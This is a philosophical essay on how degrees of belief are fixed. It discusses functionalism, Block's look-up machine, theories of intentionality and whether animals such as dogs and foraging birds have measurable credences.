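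It also assumes more about the brain than Lewis did. He was content to treat a person's whole system of beliefs and desires as one state, but we can only ask what Zee would prefer with the same credences and different desires if his credences can stay the same while his desires change.

David Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, had already raised a difficulty for this kind of answer. A being without preferences might be unable to acquire any, or acquiring them might change its beliefs. Perhaps the monk, for example, could start caring about noodles only by leaving the monastery and rethinking everything. If the monk is human, Elliott can ignore what would happen to him and consider what the same state of belief does in other people. But this doesn't help with a species of pure observers, none of whom could ever want anything. Elliott would have to say they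 have no credences, because he thinks a state without the right connection to preferences isn't a partial belief. But Christensen finds it perfectly coherent that a being could use evidence to form a graded picture of the world without caring about any of it.

It seems possible for such observers to be more confident of rain than of snow, but it's harder to say what would make their credence in rain 0.9 rather than 0.8. Perhaps the way they respond to evidence would determine the exact number, but Elliott had not seen anyone develop that idea in print when he wrote about the monk in 2019.

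### The machine that looks up its replies

Block's best-known example is a machine that behaves sensibly without thinking. It holds a conversation by typed messages for an hour. People can type only so many characters in that time, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A large team of programmers lists all those in which one party's replies are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the person answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on.

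Nobody could build this machine in practice. If the person spoke only twenty times and chose from only a thousand sentences each time, there would be 10⁶⁰ sequences of remarks to prepare for, and the Earth has only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible, since he is arguing against a claim about what intelligence is. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, not being clever. The machine would respond sensibly to anything anyone might type, but Block thinks it would have "the intelligence of a toaster", since even a good pun would be one that a programmer had thought of.

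The example extends beyond typed conversation. Block argues that an intelligent being's senses could work like a digital camera, with a limited number of possible pictures. There would then be finitely many courses of experience in any given period, and programmers could list a sensible movement for each one. A robot that followed the list would walk, talk and carry an umbrella as sensibly as Karl.

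Someone who thinks that beliefs depend only on the best interpretation of actual and possible behaviour has to say that the robot expects rain, because Karl does and the robot would always behave as he would. They could reply that the robot, unlike Karl, would stop behaving sensibly at the end of its list, but the programmers could make the list long enough for a lifetime, and Karl won't carry on forever either. They could also accept that the robot has beliefs. Block compares the robot to a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. His moves are excellent, but once we know his method, they are no longer evidence that he is good at chess.

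A functionalist can say that the robot has no beliefs because it lacks the right inner states, but this depends on which states the theory requires. The robot meets Lewis's condition of fit, which is that every course of evidence would put the agent into a state that causes sensible behaviour. Its place in the list is an inner state, its evidence determines that place, and the place determines what it does next. So a functionalist who wants to exclude the robot has to say more about how the inner states are organised.

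Elliott's account of Robo suggests what to add. If Karl came to enjoy getting wet, his existing belief that it will rain would lead him to leave his umbrella at home. Nothing in the look-up robot stays the same while its desires change. To give it a new desire, the programmers would have to write a new list, working out for themselves what someone with its supposed beliefs and the new desire should do. So we can't pick out anything in the robot and ask what preferences it would produce with other desires.

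This way of excluding the robot doesn't require agents to think as we do. Block says that if we discovered that Martians process information very differently from us, it would be chauvinistic to conclude that they don't think. He claims only that some ways of producing behaviour rule out intelligence, and he doesn't try to say exactly what the machine is missing.

### What else credences do

Elliott's account gives preferences a special place among the effects of credence, but Christensen argues that credences have many other effects that are just as familiar. Confidence that people will like her may help someone do well at a party. Low confidence can make an athlete perform badly, as when a golfer who doubts that she will make a putt can't keep her hands steady. We explain a friend's sadness by her low confidence of getting a job, and a film character's growing fear by his growing confidence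 that a stranger is in the house. A weather forecaster becomes more confident of rain because she has changed her mind about where a storm is. Patients often improve because they are confident that they have taken an effective medicine, even if it was a sugar pill.

None of these effects comes about through a choice between options. The golfer doesn't decide to let her hands shake in order to maximise her expected utility. Christensen concludes that it is arbitrary to define credence by just one of its effects. Such a definition would also leave the connections among the effects unexplained. People who would bet that there is an intruder in the house also tend to be afraid and to say that they heard someone. This is easy to explain if one state causes all three, but hard to explain if the credence is just the disposition to bet.

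Someone's emotions and inferences could also point to a different credence than her choices do. Given suitable utilities, her choices might perfectly fit a credence of 0.5 that there is an intruder, while her fear and the conclusions she draws fit 0.1 much better. So the interpretation that makes the best sense of her preferences may not be the best one overall.

Elliott agrees that an account of credence should include these other roles, but thinks they can matter less. In a simple model, a state counts as a certain credence if it plays enough of three roles:

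| Role | Weight |
|---|---|
| A (for example, its link to preferences) | 3 |
| B | 2 |
| C | 1 |

A state needs a total of at least 4, and no other state may have a higher total. It can lack B or C, but not both, because A alone isn't enough. It can't lack A, because B and C add up to only 3. So one role can be essential even if we can't fully describe credence without the others.

But we still need a reason to give preferences the most weight. Christensen found none in an earlier paper, *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (1996). People sometimes believe one thing strongly without believing what obviously follows from it, so a belief can lack its proper connections to other beliefs. He saw no reason why it couldn't lack its proper connections to preferences too.

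Elliott gives the example of a child who has overwhelming evidence that there is no werewolf in the closet but acts as if there is. We say that the child believes in the werewolf, so behaviour seems to count for more than evidence. But the example doesn't show that preferences count for more than feelings, because the child is presumably also terrified. A better example for that claim would be someone who trembles on a glass walkway high above a street but uses it every day to save a minute. We would probably say that she is almost certain it will hold, despite her fear.

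Elliott's main reason is that preferences between gambles have a structure that explains why it makes sense to call one credence twice as high as another, while fear and steadiness of hand don't seem to. This is a good reason to rely on preferences when we ask why her credence is 0.9 instead of 0.8, but a weaker reason to think that a state with no connection to preferences couldn't be a credence at all.

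### Do credences explain preferences?

Christensen's argument suggests another objection. The mushroom finder prefers to leave the mushroom because she thinks it might be deadly. If thinking so just consisted in having preferences like this one, the explanation would be empty, since we would be explaining her preference in terms of itself.

How serious this objection is depends on what we mean by a disposition. According to Block, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle held that brittleness doesn't cause a glass to break, because calling the glass brittle just means that it breaks easily. If credences were dispositions in this sense, they couldn't cause preferences. The objection therefore works against anyone who identifies credences with preferences, and perhaps also against Maher, who calls attributions of credence "essentially a device for interpreting a person's preferences".

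This argument doesn't work against functionalists, because we can identify something by its effects even if it doesn't consist in them. Putnam makes this point with diseases. Before anyone had found the virus that causes polio, doctors could identify polio only by its symptoms. But they used the word to mean whatever disease normally caused the symptoms, not the symptoms themselves, so they could later discover that some patients with all the symptoms had never had polio. Similarly, we can identify a credence as the state that normally leads to certain preferences, and still say that it caused them.

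Explaining an action by a credence tells us more than explaining that a pill makes people sleepy because it has the power to make them sleepy, since a credence has many other causes and effects. If the mushroom finder leaves the mushroom because she thinks it might be deadly, we can expect her to keep it away from the dog, and to eat it if an expert tells her it's safe. We wouldn't expect this if she left it because she hates the taste.

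### Leaving credence undefined

Eriksson and Hájek draw a different lesson from the failure of so many definitions. They propose treating "degree of belief" as a basic concept, which we use to explain other things without defining it in simpler terms. Roughly, a good basic concept should be one we already understand well enough to use, and it should help our theories explain a lot. Repeated failure to analyse a concept is a further reason to treat it as basic.

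Degree of belief meets these standards well. As Christensen notes, a moment's introspection shows someone that she is surer of tomorrow's sunrise than of rain. The concept is central to theories of rational belief and choice, and the examples of the Zen monk and the puritan show how hard it is to define. We are less familiar with the numbers. Few people could say whether their credence in rain is 0.7 or 0.75, so we can't tell from our everyday grasp of the concept what would make one of these numbers correct.

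The proposal is about a concept, whereas the problem of intentionality is about what makes it true that someone has a certain credence. We can refuse to define a word and still ask what the thing it refers to depends on. People discovered that water is H₂O without first defining "water" in terms of hydrogen. Similarly, Karl's credence in rain might depend entirely on his brain and surroundings even if no definition of "credence" mentioned either, and we would still want to know how. Calling the concept basic doesn't explain why two physically identical Karls must be equally confident of rain, or why Zee is more confident than Zed.

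The proposal may also be closer to functionalism than it looks. Putnam points out that many physicists treat length as a quantity that we can measure in countless ways but can't define by any one of them. Christensen suggests treating beliefs the same way, as things we know about through psychological laws that don't define them. But Lewis never tried to define credence by a single effect. If we can say a great deal about how credences depend on evidence and affect choices, feelings and other beliefs, a functionalist can collect all of it and look for the state that best fits it. Anyone who prefers to leave credence undefined can accept the result as a discovery about what credences are, just as chemists discovered what water is.

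## Does the account take perception and choice for granted?

To judge whether Karl's behaviour makes sense, we need to know what he has learned about the world and what he thinks he could do instead. On Lewis's account, Karl updates his credences on his evidence and then takes the option with the greatest expected utility. But evidence has content, just as beliefs do. If we use evidence to explain beliefs, and then need beliefs to explain what someone's evidence is, our explanation is circular.

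It matters a good deal what we take Karl's evidence to be. When he looked out of the window and learned that there were clouds, his credence in rain became 0.7. But suppose he learned only that the view was grey, and had thought there was an even chance of a dirty window, which makes a clear sky look grey too. His earlier credences then give

P(rain | grey) = (0.35 + 0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.375 / 0.75 = 0.5.

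The same light might reach his eyes in both cases. If getting wet has a disutility of 5 for him in the first case and 7 in the second, he would also stop carrying an umbrella at the same point in both, when carrying it has a disutility of 3.5.

In *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?*, the philosopher Adam Pautz (2013) calls this the problem of evidence. Karl's evidence depends on his experiences, which present the world as being a certain way. Pautz argues that if these experiences help determine what Karl's beliefs are about, his beliefs can't also determine what his experiences are about. But people sometimes see what they expect to see, so experience may not be independent of belief.

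Options raise a similar problem. Suppose Karl could walk to work through a covered arcade, which would keep him dry without any inconvenience, but he wrongly thinks it is locked. If we count the arcade as an option, he seems to choose badly when he takes his umbrella. If we leave it out because he thinks it is locked, we have used one of his beliefs. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021) argue in *Radical interpretation and decision theory* that an interpreter who knew only the physical facts couldn't tell which acts an agent takes to be available.

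### The trilemma

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson set two conditions for any physical explanation of belief. It must rule out a world physically just like ours in which Karl believes something different, or nothing at all. It must also end in something that depends directly on physical facts, without using further facts about content.

They doubt that Charity can help us meet the second condition at the start. We can't say what Karl ought to believe until we know what his evidence is and how likely he thought things were before he had it. So they think the interpreter must begin with Rationalisation, by getting Karl's preferences from his behaviour and then using a representation theorem to get his credences and utilities. According to Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, every existing theorem has at least one of three faults:

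- **Underdetermination:** it leaves several sets of probabilities, which disagree even about which of two propositions the agent thinks more likely.
- **Inapplicability:** its conditions on preferences are so demanding that no actual agent, and not even an ideally rational one, comes close to meeting them.
- **Inaccessibility:** it relies on attitudes that an interpreter couldn't discover from the physical facts alone.

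Jeffrey's theorem has the fault that a person's preferences may not determine which of two propositions she is more confident in. For example, someone may be more confident that it will snow in Copenhagen and she will have a successful career than that it will snow in London and she will have a successful career. Her preferences could also fit her being more confident in the second.

Savage's theorem has the second fault, because it requires acts with the same outcome in every state. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu showed in 2018 that two such acts are enough. But one of them might have to lead to the same outcome whether a meteorite soon kills everyone or humanity lasts another 200,000 years.

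Joyce and Bradley avoid Jeffrey's problem by adding to what we know about the agent, so their accounts have the third fault. Joyce adds comparisons of confidence, which we can't get from behaviour without already knowing something about the agent's mind. Bradley adds preferences between conditionals. We can offer someone a choice between chicken with white wine and beef with beer, but no choice would reveal whether she prefers "if it's chicken, there will be white wine" to "if it's beef, there will be beer".

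This is a strong argument against anyone who wants to use a theorem to derive credences from behaviour. Elliott replies that Lewis didn't need a theorem, because he had other principles. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson anticipate an appeal to Charity and answer that we would first need to know how Karl interprets his evidence. So their argument works against Lewis only if the circularity charge succeeds.

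### What the cyclist would choose

Elliott also rejects the first step, from choices to preferences. We can see why by adding numbers to the example of Karl cycling towards another cyclist in his lane. Suppose changing lanes has a utility of −1, stopping −4, a collision −20, and continuing without a collision 0. Karl is 90% sure that the other cyclist will go round him, so continuing has an expected utility of 0.1 × (−20) = −2. He therefore prefers changing lanes to continuing, and continuing to stopping.

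Now suppose he finds that he can't change lanes. He suspects that the other cyclist can't either, and his credence that they will go round him falls to 0.7. Continuing now has an expected utility of −6, so he stops, although he previously preferred to continue.

The rule of expected utility connects his choices in a situation with his preferences in that situation, but it doesn't imply that his preferences stay the same when he learns that an option is no longer available. We can still infer something about his present preferences from his choices with fewer options, but only if we know what he would learn from losing the others.

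### Two stages or one?

One way to avoid the circle is to settle what Karl perceives and does before we ask what he believes. Williams develops such a theory in *The Metaphysics of Representation*. Its first stage relies on biological functions, which are roughly the effects for which natural selection has preserved something, as it has preserved hearts for pumping blood. According to Pautz's description of the theory in *Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory* (2021), Karl sees something red and round if he is in a brain state with the function of tracking red, round things. The states that guide his actions also get their contents from their functions. In the second stage, we look for the beliefs and desires that make the best sense of what he does, given what he perceives.

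Williams also has to settle Karl's options in the first stage, and his example of the "option-fatalist" shows why. An option-fatalist is always certain that her only option is the act she goes on to perform. That act has the greatest expected utility whatever else she believes and wants, because she has nothing to compare it with. Rationalisation therefore lets us interpret anyone as an option-fatalist. Karl could be taking his umbrella because he thinks he can't do otherwise, in which case we can't infer from his act whether he expects rain.

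Elliott thinks we can rule this out by asking what Karl could reasonably believe. Someone with an ordinary history of evidence wouldn't think only one act was ever possible. Williams can't easily give this answer, because he has to settle what Karl's options are before settling what Karl believes. Elliott doubts that anyone can settle the options first, but thinks we don't need to.

On Elliott's reading of Lewis, we define experiences, beliefs, desires and options together. We can add an experience to our crude definition of expecting rain:

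There are states w, x, y and z such that dark clouds typically cause w, w typically causes x, x and y together typically cause z, and z typically causes the person to pick up an umbrella.

Seeing clouds is now being in whatever state takes the place of w. We identify that state by both its causes and its effects, so a state that dark clouds typically cause is a poor candidate if it doesn't lead to the beliefs and behaviour we would expect from someone who has seen them.

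We can treat options the same way. We look for a set of options that suits the beliefs we assign to Karl, and check that what he does is the best of them by his credences and utilities. If the best overall interpretation is that he thinks the arcade is locked, walking through it isn't one of his options.

Defining the states together removes the circularity. The equations a + b = 10 and a − b = 4 together determine both numbers, although neither equation alone determines either one. Similarly, we don't have to know what Karl sees before asking what he believes, because the whole network of states connects to physical causes at one end and bodily movements at the other. The influence of expectations on perception is another connection in that network.

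But simultaneous equations can have many solutions, and treating experiences and options as unknowns gives us more ways to fit the same behaviour. Observing more behaviour can sometimes help us choose between them. Suppose Karl wipes the window and sees clouds. If he had already seen them, he will still stop carrying his umbrella at 3.5. If he had learned only that the view was grey, his credence in rain will rise from 0.5 to 0.7, and he will stop at 0.7 × 7 = 4.9. The two interpretations therefore make different predictions, although this test assumes that he sees clouds once the window is clean.

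Pautz describes a harder case, meant as an objection to theories like Williams's. On a distant planet, every object is black or white. Every black object has a red one inside it, and every white object has a green one. Nobody can open the objects, and a very fast chemical process keeps the inner and outer colours in step. When Karl looks at a black object, his brain state tracks both the black surface and the red interior. Does he see black or red?

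It's not clear how Elliott's reply would help here, since Karl might behave the same way on either interpretation. We could say that there is no fact about which colour his beliefs are about, but Pautz thinks it makes no sense to say the same about how the object looks to him. Elliott admits that Lewis gave no complete account of how experiences depend on physical facts, but adds that nobody else has either.

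### Tree rings and frogs

Some philosophers have used causes or functions to explain beliefs without first asking what makes sense given an agent's evidence and options. Weng Hong Tang examines two such theories in *Intentionality and Partial Belief*.

The first is Stalnaker's. Under optimal conditions, a tree has ten rings only if, and because, it is ten years old. Stalnaker holds that to believe something is, similarly, to be in a state that under optimal conditions we would be in only if, and because, it was true. This allows for false beliefs, since conditions may not be optimal. On a dark night, for example, we may mistake a cow for a horse.

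The second theory is Ruth Millikan's. When a fly comes near a frog, the frog's visual system produces a state that its feeding system uses to catch the fly. Millikan holds that this state represents a fly because the presence of a fly explains how frogs have got food by using such states. If the frog snaps at a speck of dust, it has made a mistake. On her theory, beliefs also get their contents from the conditions that explain the success of the systems that use them.

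Tang argues that these theories suit all-or-nothing beliefs but not credences. If someone has credence 0.01 in rain under optimal conditions, we wouldn't expect it to be raining. If we applied the theories only to credences above 0.5, they still wouldn't distinguish a credence of 0.7 in rain from one of 0.8, since both would indicate rain.

A further problem for Millikan's theory is that the condition under which an animal gets fed can change with the strength of its credence, even when the credence is still about the same thing. For example, an animal might think that there is food either on its right, where it would be worth 1, or on its left, where it would be worth 3. If its credence in food on the right is 0.7, going right is worth 0.7 and going left is worth 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, so it goes left, and its feeding system succeeds only if the food is on the *left*. If its credence in food on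 the right is 0.8, going right is worth 0.8 and going left is worth only 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so it goes right, and the system succeeds only if the food is on the right.

Perhaps we could first explain full beliefs and then explain credences by their relations to full beliefs. Tang replies that someone might have many credences and hardly any full beliefs. If we can explain her credences in some other way, we can explain ours the same way. That explanation would also cover full beliefs, if they are a matter of credences, desires and dispositions to act. Stalnaker's and Millikan's theories would then be unnecessary. Tang assumes this view of full belief without arguing for it at length, so someone who thinks full belief is a separate state could reject this step.

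Saying instead that a credence has whatever content it would have if it were a full belief raises two problems. A credence of 0.7 couldn't have been a state of certainty, and we would already need to know its content to know which full belief to compare it with.

The most natural fix is to match credences to objective probabilities, so that under optimal conditions someone has credence 0.7 in rain only when the probability of rain is 0.7. This fails for the coin with either two heads or two tails, since the sensible credence in heads is 0.5 but the objective probability is either 0 or 1. Nothing has misled us and our minds are working properly, so it's hard to say conditions aren't optimal. Counting how often heads comes up when we have this credence doesn't help, because a two-headed coin lands heads every time.

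Evidential probability works for the coin, but not for our credence in the evidence itself. Given our total evidence, the probability of that evidence is 1, but Tang thinks a sensible person would be slightly less than certain of it. A match with either kind of probability is also irrelevant to Millikan's theory, because an animal with credence 0.7 that there is food on the right can go right and find it even if the probability was 0.75.

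Tang's argument extends to Fred Dretske's theory, which also relies on functions, but Tang doesn't claim that every causal or teleological theory fails. Tang leaves aside David Papineau's theory, which starts with desires, and Jerry Fodor's, which starts with representations simpler than beliefs. The argument doesn't seem to apply to Williams's theory, because he uses functions only for perception and action and explains credences through interpretation, an approach Tang thinks suits them well.

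On a theory like Fodor's, causes could determine what an inner symbol is about, while something else, such as a confidence signal in the brain, could determine how strongly the person believes it. But Pautz thinks that giving inner symbols fixed contents has strange results. Suppose Karl is happily eating ice cream. For ten seconds, his brain swaps the relevant symbols for ones meaning that the ice cream tastes disgusting and that he wants something disgusting, but his experiences and behaviour don't change. Such a theory implies that Karl briefly believes the ice cream is disgusting and wants it for that reason, which seems absurd.

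### Starting with experience

Pautz's own solution starts with conscious experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* describes a family of theories on which intentionality comes from consciousness, the felt side of mental life, instead of from causes or functional roles. Some defenders of these theories think that thoughts have their own special feel, which determines their contents. Pautz rejects this and relies only on sensory experience and the experience of acting.

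When Karl sees a tomato, he is aware of something red and round, and Pautz doesn't try to explain this awareness in physical terms. The awareness gives Karl a reason to believe that something red and round is there. We can then work out his beliefs and desires in roughly Lewis's way. Suppose Karl sees a rock flying at his head and moves aside. What he sees counts against interpreting him as wanting the rock to hit him and believing that it is flying away but will turn round if he moves.

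Similarly, Pautz counts a movement as one of Karl's actions if Karl experiences himself as making it happen. This criterion distinguishes actions from twitches without mentioning beliefs or desires. But it doesn't settle what else Karl thought he could do, so we may still need to work out his options and beliefs together, as Elliott suggests.

Pautz's main argument for treating experience as basic is that experience seems to depend on the brain and not on what the brain tracks. Suppose a brain came into existence by accident in empty space and went through all the same states as Karl's. Pautz thinks research on perception and the brain supports the view that it would have the same experiences, including one of something round, despite never having had contact with round things. If so, being aware of roundness can't consist in any causal relation to round things. On this view, Karl's brain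 also determines whether he sees black or red on the distant planet.

The drawback is that we need basic laws connecting brain states with experiences, though Pautz hopes a handful will be enough. If these laws could have been different, two physically identical Karls could have different experiences and therefore different beliefs, which Lewis assumed was impossible. If the laws couldn't have been different, the two Karls must match, but we still can't explain why a particular brain state is an experience of red rather than green. Pautz also takes for granted facts about what people have reason to believe, which Lewis hoped to explain in physical terms.

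We don't learn much about strength by starting with experience either. Pautz's 2013 paper leaves degrees of belief aside. Karl's experience of a grey view gives him some reason to expect rain, but whether his credence should be 0.5 or 0.7 also depends on what he already thought about clouds and dirty windows.

Pautz's view also implies that a creature without experiences has no determinate beliefs, however sensibly it behaves. If the look-up robot feels nothing, this gives us another reason to deny that it expects rain. But the view also means that we have to know whether a frog or a mouse has experiences, and what they are like, before we can say what it believes.

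## How can a creature without language have degrees of belief?

The American philosopher Norman Malcolm tells a story about a dog chasing a cat. The cat runs towards an oak, swerves at the last moment and goes up a nearby maple. The dog doesn't see this. It stops at the oak, paws at the trunk and barks into the branches. Most people watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and Malcolm thinks they would almost certainly be right.

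Davidson questions this in "Rational Animals" (1982). The oak is also the oldest tree in sight, so he asks whether the dog thinks that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. A person could believe that the cat went up the oak without believing this, because she might think that another tree is older. With the dog, it's hard even to make sense of the question. We could say only that there is a certain tree that the dog thinks the cat went up, and leave open how the dog thinks of that tree. Davidson replies that the dog must think of it in some way. If the dog thinks of it as a tree, it presumably needs many other beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need water and can burn. Davidson had already argued in "Thought and Talk" (1975) that before a belief can be about something, "there must be endless true beliefs about that matter", a passage that Starzak and Newen quote in *How to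 ascribe beliefs to animals*.

*Do Animals Have Beliefs?* (Stich 1979) raises a similar doubt about Fido, a dog who watches his master bury a meaty bone and then digs at the spot. Fido has no idea what bones do in a body. He wouldn't recognise the collar bone of a blue whale, and nobody could explain to him the difference between a real bone and a tasty plastic one. If a person were this ignorant and couldn't learn any better, we wouldn't say she had beliefs about bones. The same goes for meat, yards and burying, so it seems we can't truthfully complete the sentence "Fido believes that…".

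Yet Stich finds the case for animal beliefs just as tempting. If a man's beliefs and desires explain why he fetches a beer from the fridge, it would be remarkable if nothing similar explained why a dog fetches a bone. The philosopher David Armstrong suggested that dogs do have beliefs with exact contents, which psychologists might take generations to discover. Stich replies that the trouble lies in how we attribute contents. We can describe someone's belief in our own words only if they share enough of our other beliefs, and a dog doesn't. He concludes that the question of whether animals have beliefs is moot, and that learning more about them wouldn't settle it.

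### The idea of being mistaken

Davidson concedes that the points about trees show at most that there can't be much thought without language. His main argument is that a creature with any beliefs must have the concept of belief, and that only a creature with language can have that concept.

The first step relies on surprise. Suppose someone believes there is a coin in her pocket, empties the pocket and finds nothing. She is surprised and not merely startled, because she realises what she believed was false. Davidson thinks nobody could have a stock of beliefs without being open to such surprises, so every believer must have the idea that beliefs can be true or false.

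The second step is that this idea comes from communication. To understand each other, two people have to think about the same things and recognise that they might disagree about them. Davidson compares this to judging distance. A person bolted to one spot could tell an object's direction but often not its distance, whereas someone who can move can look at it from two places. When two people talk about an object, each gives the other a second viewpoint. "Thought and Talk" connects belief with language in a related way. As Ellis explains in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, Davidson thinks we need the concept of belief to make sense of people who accept false sentences, and that we come to understand the concept by interpreting them. But Davidson admits he does not know how to show that communication is the only possible source of the idea.

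In *Davidson on Believers*, Roskies objects that no single meaning of "concept of belief" makes both steps of Davidson's argument true. On one reading, having the concept means understanding that other people can have false beliefs. Many psychologists think children acquire this understanding at about four, but much younger children already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", so they have beliefs without the concept. If having the concept means only grasping that the world can differ from how one takes it to be, infants seem to grasp this before they can talk, since they look longer at events they didn't expect. Davidson could answer that the infants are only startled, but he would then need to explain why a creature that is startled, and changes its expectations as a result, doesn't count as having beliefs.

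*Animal Belief* (2000) also judges Davidson's argument inadequate, but defends the same conclusion by adding that a believer must be able to distinguish a change in its beliefs from a change in the world, which takes language. A bird might expect berries in a hedge and find none, either because something has eaten them or because the bird was wrong about the hedge. If it came back next autumn in the first case but not in the second, it would be treating the two cases differently in a sensible way, and it isn't obvious that it would need words to do so.

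Davidson's example also involves an all-or-nothing belief. If someone has credence 0.7 in rain and the day stays dry, she hasn't believed anything false, and she just lowers her credence. A creature could learn a great deal this way without ever judging that one of its beliefs was false. Davidson could insist that the creature must still understand that rain doesn't depend on what it thinks, but Lewis's condition of fit requires only that the creature's evidence put it into states that cause sensible behaviour.

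### What the dog's belief is about

If contents are labels for functional states, a dog doesn't need a sentence in its head to think something, and we don't need to find an English sentence that exactly matches its thought. *Thoughts Animals Can Think* (2001) recommends describing animals' thoughts with theories that don't treat contents as linguistic, such as Stalnaker's, which treats them as sets of possible worlds.

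For Malcolm's dog, we might start with three kinds of situation: the cat is in the tree in front of the dog, the cat is in another tree, or the cat has run off. We could give these credences of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. If the ages of the trees make no difference to what the dog would do, we have no reason to divide the situations further. The dog then has a credence that the cat is in this tree, but no credence, high or low, that it is in the oldest tree. This sort of interpretation seemed absurd when it left Karl with no opinion about whether the world continued beyond his surroundings, but it seems about right for a dog and the ages of trees.

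Some doubt about content remains. The dog might be after a cat in particular, or after anything small and furry that runs away. We could test this by letting a squirrel run down the trunk. If the dog never treats cats and squirrels differently, we can describe its situations in terms of small, furry things. Stich is right that "bone" and "cat" suggest more than a dog can know, but that is a reason to use coarser labels rather than none.

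Schwarz takes a similar view in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, holding that many animals have an inner representation of their surroundings that a credence function usefully models. This leaves open what the representation is like. Starzak and Newen mention the philosophers José Luis Bermúdez and Elisabeth Camp, who think that some animals represent the world in something more like a map or diagram than a sentence. A map could show an animal where the food is without a subject or a verb. But Bermúdez holds that without sentence-like structure, animals can't make logical inferences or have beliefs about beliefs.

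A map also needs some way to show degrees. It could use darker shading for places that are more likely to contain food. But suppose a hedge and a pond both have the shade for 0.5. Either the food is certainly in one of the two places, or each place has an independent even chance of containing food, so both might be empty. If a bird finds nothing in the hedge, it should hurry to the pond in the first case, but be no more hopeful about the pond than before in the second. A single shaded map doesn't distinguish these cases. A collection of weighted maps does, but that is already very close to a credence function over possible situations.

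### Gambles without words

The strength of a belief is also hard to measure in a creature without language. A person can tell us what odds she would accept on rain, or compare two gambles that are new to her. Ramsey's method depends on this, because it attaches prizes to whatever proposition we want to ask about. To measure the dog's credence that the cat is in the oak, we would have to offer it something like a biscuit if the cat is there, and find out what it would accept instead. We can't explain this offer to a dog. We could train it to expect a biscuit from a lever whenever a cat is in the oak, but the training would also teach it how often cats are in the oak, so we would no longer be measuring its original credence.

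It's easier to let an animal learn how often different levers give a biscuit, but this is slow. Suppose a lever has given a biscuit on seven of ten presses. The probability of this is about 0.27 if the lever's true rate is 0.7, and about 0.20 if it is 0.8, so even a perfect learner could hardly tell the two rates apart yet. The animal also eats the biscuits, and values each one less as it fills up. At the end we know something about what it expects from levers, but this is mostly what we taught it to expect.

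Ramsey's method also requires many different gambles. The Stanford students could understand a new gamble as soon as someone described it, but an animal would have to learn each one by experience, so an experimenter could offer it only a few.

### A bird looking for food

Animals face some gambles without any training, especially when they look for food. Ecologists use decision theory to study these choices and, as Roskies notes, often find them close to optimal.

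A bird is searching a hedge that may contain a hidden store of food. If the food is there, each hour of searching has an even chance of finding it. The bird could instead spend the hour in a field, where there are always worms. Each fruitless hour should make it less confident that the hedge contains any food. If it started with a credence of 0.8, its credence after one hour is

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2) = 0.67.

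Here are two birds with different credences and utilities:

| Fruitless hours so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bird's credence (food worth 10) | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.2 |
| Expected gain from another hour | 4 | 3.33 | 2.5 | 1.67 | 1 |
| Second bird's credence (food worth 4) | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Expected gain from another hour | 1.88 | 1.78 | 1.6 | 1.33 | 1 |

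If an hour in the field is worth slightly more than 1, both birds abandon the hedge after four hours. So we can't tell from this whether a bird was fairly confident of finding something very good or very confident of finding something less good. But if the field improves to 1.5 an hour, the second bird leaves after three hours and the first still stays for four. Their credences fall at different speeds as the evidence comes in, and this helps us to separate credence from utility. (We have to assume that we know how much the bird values the better field.)

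Suppose a bird is certain that there is food either in a hedge or by a pond, and has only a few hours of daylight left. Its credence in the hedge is 0.8, and the food is worth the same in both places, so searching the hedge is at first four times as good as searching the pond. After two fruitless hours in the hedge, its credences are equal, so it should then divide its time evenly. If the bird searches this way, we can infer that credence times utility was initially four times as great for the hedge as for the pond. But the bird would do the same if it thought the two places equally likely and expected berries in the hedge that it liked four times as much as the snails by the pond.

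We can separate these possibilities by exchanging the two foods. Let p and q be the bird's credences in the hedge and the pond, and let b and s be the utilities of berries and snails. The ratio between the hedge and the pond is (p/q) × (b/s) before the exchange and (p/q) × (s/b) after it. If we multiply the two ratios, the utilities cancel out:

(p/q)² = ratio before × ratio after.

If the ratio is 4 both times, the bird thinks the hedge is four times as likely as the pond. If the ratio drops from 4 to 1, the bird thinks the hedge is twice as likely as the pond and likes berries twice as much as snails. If the ratio drops from 4 to ¼, so that the bird now gives the pond a two-hour head start, the bird thinks the two places are equally likely.

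This gives us a ratio of credences without words or money, but only on several assumptions. The bird may prefer eating in the hedge because hawks hunt over the pond. If this makes any food worth twice as much to it there, a ratio of 4 both times means that it thinks the hedge only twice as likely. This is the old problem of state-dependent utilities. The ratio also depends on how good the bird thinks it is at searching. If it thinks that an hour's search has only a one in four chance of finding food that is there, a two-hour head start indicates a ratio of (4/3)², or about 1.8, instead of 4. And the bird has to discover that the foods have changed places, which may also change its opinion about where food is likely to be.

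We also can't infer from the division of time how confident the bird is that there is food in either place. Credences of 0.8 and 0.2 have the same ratio as credences of 0.4 and 0.1, but the second pair leaves an even chance that the bird will find nothing in either place. To tell which pair it has, we would have to see when it gives up on both places. Even then, if the bird changes places only roughly on the hour, we could infer only a range of credences, and perhaps nothing about the bird makes any exact number in that range correct.

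### From birds to thermostats

A credence of 0.8 and a utility of 10 predict when the first bird leaves a hedge, whatever an hour in the field is worth. A simpler rule, that the bird leaves after four fruitless hours, predicts its behaviour equally well in the ordinary field, but we would need a new rule for each other field. If an hour in the field becomes worth 2, the bird leaves after three hours, and if it becomes worth 3, after two.

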